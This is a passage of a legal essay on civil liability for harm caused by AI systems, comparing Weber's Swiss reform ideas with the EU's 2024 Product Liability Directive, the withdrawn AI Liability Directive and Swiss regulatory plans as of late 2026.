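If neither the developer nor the operator is liable under existing law, only new legislation can give the victim a claim. In his 2022 article, Weber mentions two possible reforms for Switzerland, both of which would extend strict liability. Parliament could introduce strict liability for producing or using AI systems in particular sectors, or it could introduce general strict liability for AI, combined with compulsory insurance.

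### Sector rules or a general rule

Suppose a cleaning robot in a shopping centre runs into a customer and breaks her hip. No Swiss statute creates strict liability for cleaning robots, so she normally has to prove a defect or somebody's carelessness. Under general strict liability, she would only have to prove that the robot caused her injury, and the insurer would pay even if the cleaning firm had gone bankrupt. Sector rules would help her only if Parliament had included cleaning robots in the sectors it chose.

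General strict liability also has drawbacks. The maker of a program that sorts holiday photos would need insurance, as would the maker of a robot. The statute would also have to define AI, which would leave out an older robot that follows a fixed route, even though it can injure someone just as easily. Weber wants Swiss rules to be technology-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with a liability rule for AI alone. Sector rules can avoid this problem by covering a type of machine regardless of its software, as road traffic law does with cars.

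Weber offers the two as examples from the EU debate and doesn't choose between them. He refers to Braun Binder and colleagues for the details and does not say whether the developer or the operator should be strictly liable. At the end of the article, he writes that liability law is more complicated than other fields because legislators should consider a combination of general and sector-specific rules. His only hint about the general rules is a bracketed reference to extended "product liability".

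He may mean that the Product Liability Act should cover software in every sector, while strict liability should apply only to unusually dangerous uses. That would be a sensible division, because whether a sailor or a hospital uses a download clearly affects the danger but should not affect whether the download counts as a product.

Strict liability was still a serious option in the EU debate when Weber wrote. In October 2020, the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance. The Commission's September 2022 proposals did not include such liability.

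### A framework law on the blockchain model

Weber would put the Swiss changes into a framework law modeled on the Swiss act on distributed ledger technology (DLT), the technology behind blockchains. For that act, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, looked for gaps and obstacles in existing statutes, whereas Liechtenstein enacted a comprehensive blockchain law. The Swiss parliament then unanimously passed an act that amended only the statutes with those gaps and obstacles.

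Weber's main reason is that AI is still changing quickly. He expects new problems to appear within months or years, and state legislation usually arrives late. He also thinks that different sectors need different rules, since the health sector does not necessarily need the same requirements as the car industry. In Swiss financial regulation, for example, the authorities wanted to replace sector laws with general ones but had to keep separate acts for banks, insurers and investment funds.

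Weber accepts that Swiss rules must be compatible with EU law, because Swiss firms sell in the EU. But he argues that equivalent rules need not be identical, as has been the case in data protection law for years. He also thinks Switzerland should not hastily give up the competitive advantage that lighter regulation might bring, since many customers for AI systems are outside the EU.

"Framework law" is a slightly misleading name for this model, because the DLT act consists of amendments to other statutes and has little content of its own. Weber recognises that AI would need more than amendments and suggests new laws on subjects such as discrimination and IT security. For liability, though, amending existing statutes should work well. Parliament could add software to the definition of a product in one sentence, and put strict liability for a dangerous machine into the statute that already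 governs its sector.

Weber also wants self-regulation to play a part. In his 2021 article, he writes that debates about private uses of AI must focus on allocating duties and responsibilities appropriately, and that the state could intervene only where private actors find no suitable solution. Self-regulation is less promising for liability than for technical standards. An industry code might specify how often a firm should test its cleaning robots, and a court could use the code to decide what due care requires, but the code would not give the injured customer a claim. Weber notes that private rules are hard to enforce and that breaking them does not necessarily lead to a sanction.

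His general approach was much the same two years later. In *Special Issue*, the editorial to a Jusletter IT issue on AI and law, Weber (2024) rejects a comprehensive Swiss AI act of over 100 pages. He prefers specific amendments, mostly sector-specific but sometimes cross-sector, and sees an advantage in Switzerland's "rather leisurely pace" because it can learn from experience abroad. He counts an appropriate liability regime among the important topics, but Isabelle Wildhaber of the University of St. Gallen wrote the article on it. Weber does not appear to have published a view of either the AILD or the 2024 PLD, so the comparisons below with his criteria are not his own.

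### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853, the "2024 PLD") applies to products that come on to the market after 9 December 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU product liability for AI and software*, 2025). The 1985 PLD continues to govern older products. Member states must turn the new directive into national law. The German Bundestag scheduled a vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

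The directive answers Weber's main question by counting software as a product, whether the customer downloads it, uses it online or buys it inside a machine. According to EUbusiness, this includes AI systems, and people can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

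Weber also wanted clarification on digital services. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its use. Live charts for an autopilot could meet this test, and both the autopilot's manufacturer and the chart supplier might then be liable for harm caused by a wrong depth. Mere information, such as the contents of an e-book about sailing, is not a product.

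The directive's approach to systems that learn is close to the position of Braun Binder and colleagues. As Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* explains, products that learn after release can be defective, and manufacturers are meant to be liable if such products develop unexpectedly dangerous behaviour. A court must also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control and whether it met the relevant safety requirements, such as those in the AI Act.

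Control was important to Weber too, but he argued that the developer has less of it once users train the system. Under the 2024 PLD, manufacturers keep control as long as they can supply software updates. The maker of a connected cleaning robot may therefore be liable for a defect that arises years after the sale, including one caused by the lack of a security update. This seems a better test than Weber's for connected devices, because a firm that can quickly replace the software can often correct what the system has learned.

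If the shopping centre substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's agreement and puts it back into service, the centre counts as a manufacturer. The idea of risk spheres would lead to the same result. As with the Swiss defence of improper modification, parties will dispute how much retraining counts as a substantial modification.

The development risk defence remains, although member states may abolish it. For connected products, it is narrower than before because the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while it still controlled the product. The directive doesn't specify whether general knowledge that learning systems can behave dangerously defeats the defence, so Swiss scholars' disagreement on this point could recur in EU courts.

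The new rules on evidence help victims most. The customer with the broken hip must still prove her case. But once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Speeding up towards a person standing in front of it would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

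Another presumption is meant for opaque systems. If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume it once the customer shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

How much the presumptions help will vary by country. RAILS's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, a conference report, says they probably do not change the standard of proof (how sure a judge has to be). That standard differs between member states, and the report describes the German approach to evidence as very strict.

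The directive also does not cover several of the losses discussed earlier. It has no 500-euro threshold, but the ferry company still cannot claim for its boat, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, so a householder whose computer orders unwanted heating oil must still rely on her contract. A cleaning firm that merely operates a robot is not liable under the directive, even if it supervises the machine badly.

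### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The Commission wanted to deal with operators in a second directive, the AILD. IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* describes it as a companion to the revised PLD that would have harmonised parts of the member states' fault-based liability rules for AI. The European Commission's *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), the German text of the proposal, covers only liability outside contract. Victims would have sued under national law, with some help in proving their case, and the directive would not have created a new ground of liability.

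Suppose the cleaning firm failed to install an update that the robot's instructions required. The customer can prove this carelessness and that the robot drove into her, but she may be unable to prove that the robot would have stopped with the update. The AILD would have allowed the court to presume this link between the firm's fault and the robot's behaviour if the link was reasonably likely and the duty the firm breached was meant to prevent such injuries. The firm could have rebutted the presumption, perhaps by showing that the update changed only the robot's voice.

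For AI systems that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, the defendant could have avoided it by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. Otherwise, the customer would have had to prove fault herself.

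The AILD was therefore quite different from both reforms Weber mentioned. If the cleaning firm had done everything the law required, it would have owed the customer nothing. The proposal fits better with his remark that legislators could define duties of care in advance under traditional law. In the EU, the AI Act supplies many such duties. Switzerland has no comparable act, so copying the AILD alone would have given Swiss victims a presumption that applied to fewer breaches.

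In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still determines when operators are liable, so a victim's position can depend on where the accident happens.

### The case for and against strict liability

One objection to new liability rules is that the existing principles are good enough. A working group of the German federal states took this view in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a report published by North Rhine-Westphalia's justice administration. The group found no reason in the two proposals of September 2022 to depart from the principles of German liability law, which, like Swiss law, treats strict liability as the exception. Neither proposal made operators strictly liable, so the objection would apply even more strongly to a general strict liability rule of the kind Weber mentioned.

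Legislatures have traditionally reserved strict liability for particular dangerous activities, such as driving, but AI is used in many activities, some more dangerous than others. A surgical robot can injure a patient, for example, while a spelling checker cannot, even though the two may rely on similar techniques.

In the abstract of her article in the 2024 special issue, Wildhaber argues that existing strict liability already covers many accidents involving AI, such as those caused by self-driving cars and drones. She recommends revising the Product Safety Act and the Product Liability Act and adding rules for particular sectors, rather than adopting the AILD or strict liability for AI as such. Her approach is convincing for machines on the road or in the air, but it helps the customer in the shopping centre only if the customer can prove a defect or Parliament makes a rule for that kind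 of robot.

*KI in der Schweiz* (2026), a position paper by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, warns that hasty or excessive regulation could stifle AI's opportunities and that other countries would benefit. It accepts only selective changes to existing laws. Such changes could include a rule for one sector, but hardly compulsory insurance for every firm that uses AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study the European Parliament published in July 2025 for its Committee on Legal Affairs, Andrea Bertolini instead recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Bertolini argues that this would avoid differing rules across member states and make liability more certain and efficient.

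Making a single operator responsible would help customers, who wouldn't have to find out which firm made the mistake. The operator could also insure against a known risk. The argument about different national rules matters less inside Switzerland, because the Code of Obligations applies in every canton.

Much depends on what counts as high-risk. Müller explains that the draft AI Act applied the term to products that required an outside safety assessment, to their safety components, and to stand-alone systems in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. That list suits a law that also protects fundamental rights, but it would be an odd basis for strict liability. It includes software that ranks job applicants, yet could leave out a heavy cleaning robot if the manufacturer may assess its safety itself.

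Revising the Product Liability Act and adding strict liability for machines that can seriously injure bystanders looks better for Switzerland than a general rule for AI. This approach would help most people with physical injuries without requiring insurance for harmless programs. It would also fit the mix of general and sector rules that Weber expected. But Parliament would have to keep a list of the machines covered up to date, and the first victims of a new type of machine might still go without compensation.

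### Swiss reform in late 2026

The Federal Council has chosen an approach to AI much like Weber's. In February 2025, the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) reviewed the options in its *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz*. BAKOM's accompanying legal analysis concluded that Swiss law already applies fully to AI but needs some changes, and that moving closer to the EU's AI Act would require extensive legislation. The Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt Swiss law sector by sector.

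Progress has been slow. A draft for consultation was still expected by the end of 2026, according to Universität St. Gallen's *Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2026), the programme of a March conference. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that the Federal Council gave an update on 28 October 2026, with the consultation set for spring 2027. General rules are to cover only matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and discrimination. Other changes should be as sector-specific as possible, and industry codes and guidelines will remain voluntary.

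Swiss IT Magazine does not mention product liability. Product liability would be hard to fit into this plan, because the definition of a product matters in every sector but is not primarily a question of fundamental rights. Wildhaber complained in 2024 that Swiss politicians and the press had hardly discussed product liability for AI, although Swiss scholars agreed that the Act needed revision.

Reform of product safety law is further ahead. That law determines which goods firms may sell and when the authorities can intervene, but does not provide compensation. Lagger, Chammah and Schellhas (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that a draft revision of the Product Safety Act went out for consultation in June 2026. The draft would adopt essential parts of the EU's current product safety rules, including those on online trade. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will neue Vorschriften für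 Onlinehandel* (2026) also emphasises online shopping. Clearer safety requirements could help an injured person show what she was entitled to expect of a product, but they would not give her the benefit of the EU's disclosure rules or presumptions.

Swiss and EU product liability law, nearly identical since 1994, will therefore diverge. Suppose a Swiss manufacturer sells the same new model of cleaning robot in Konstanz, Germany, and in neighbouring Kreuzlingen, Switzerland. Under the new German law, a customer injured in Konstanz will be able to ask for the robot's logs and rely on a presumption that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, while a customer injured in the same way in Kreuzlingen will have to prove the defect under the Act of 1993. The manufacturer must prepare for the stricter EU rules anyway, so keeping the old Swiss law saves it less than one might expect.

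The DLT act gives some idea of how long a change might take. Its consultation began in March 2019, and its last provisions came into force about 28 months later, in August 2021. On the same timetable, AI rules that go out for consultation in spring 2027 would be in force around mid-2029.
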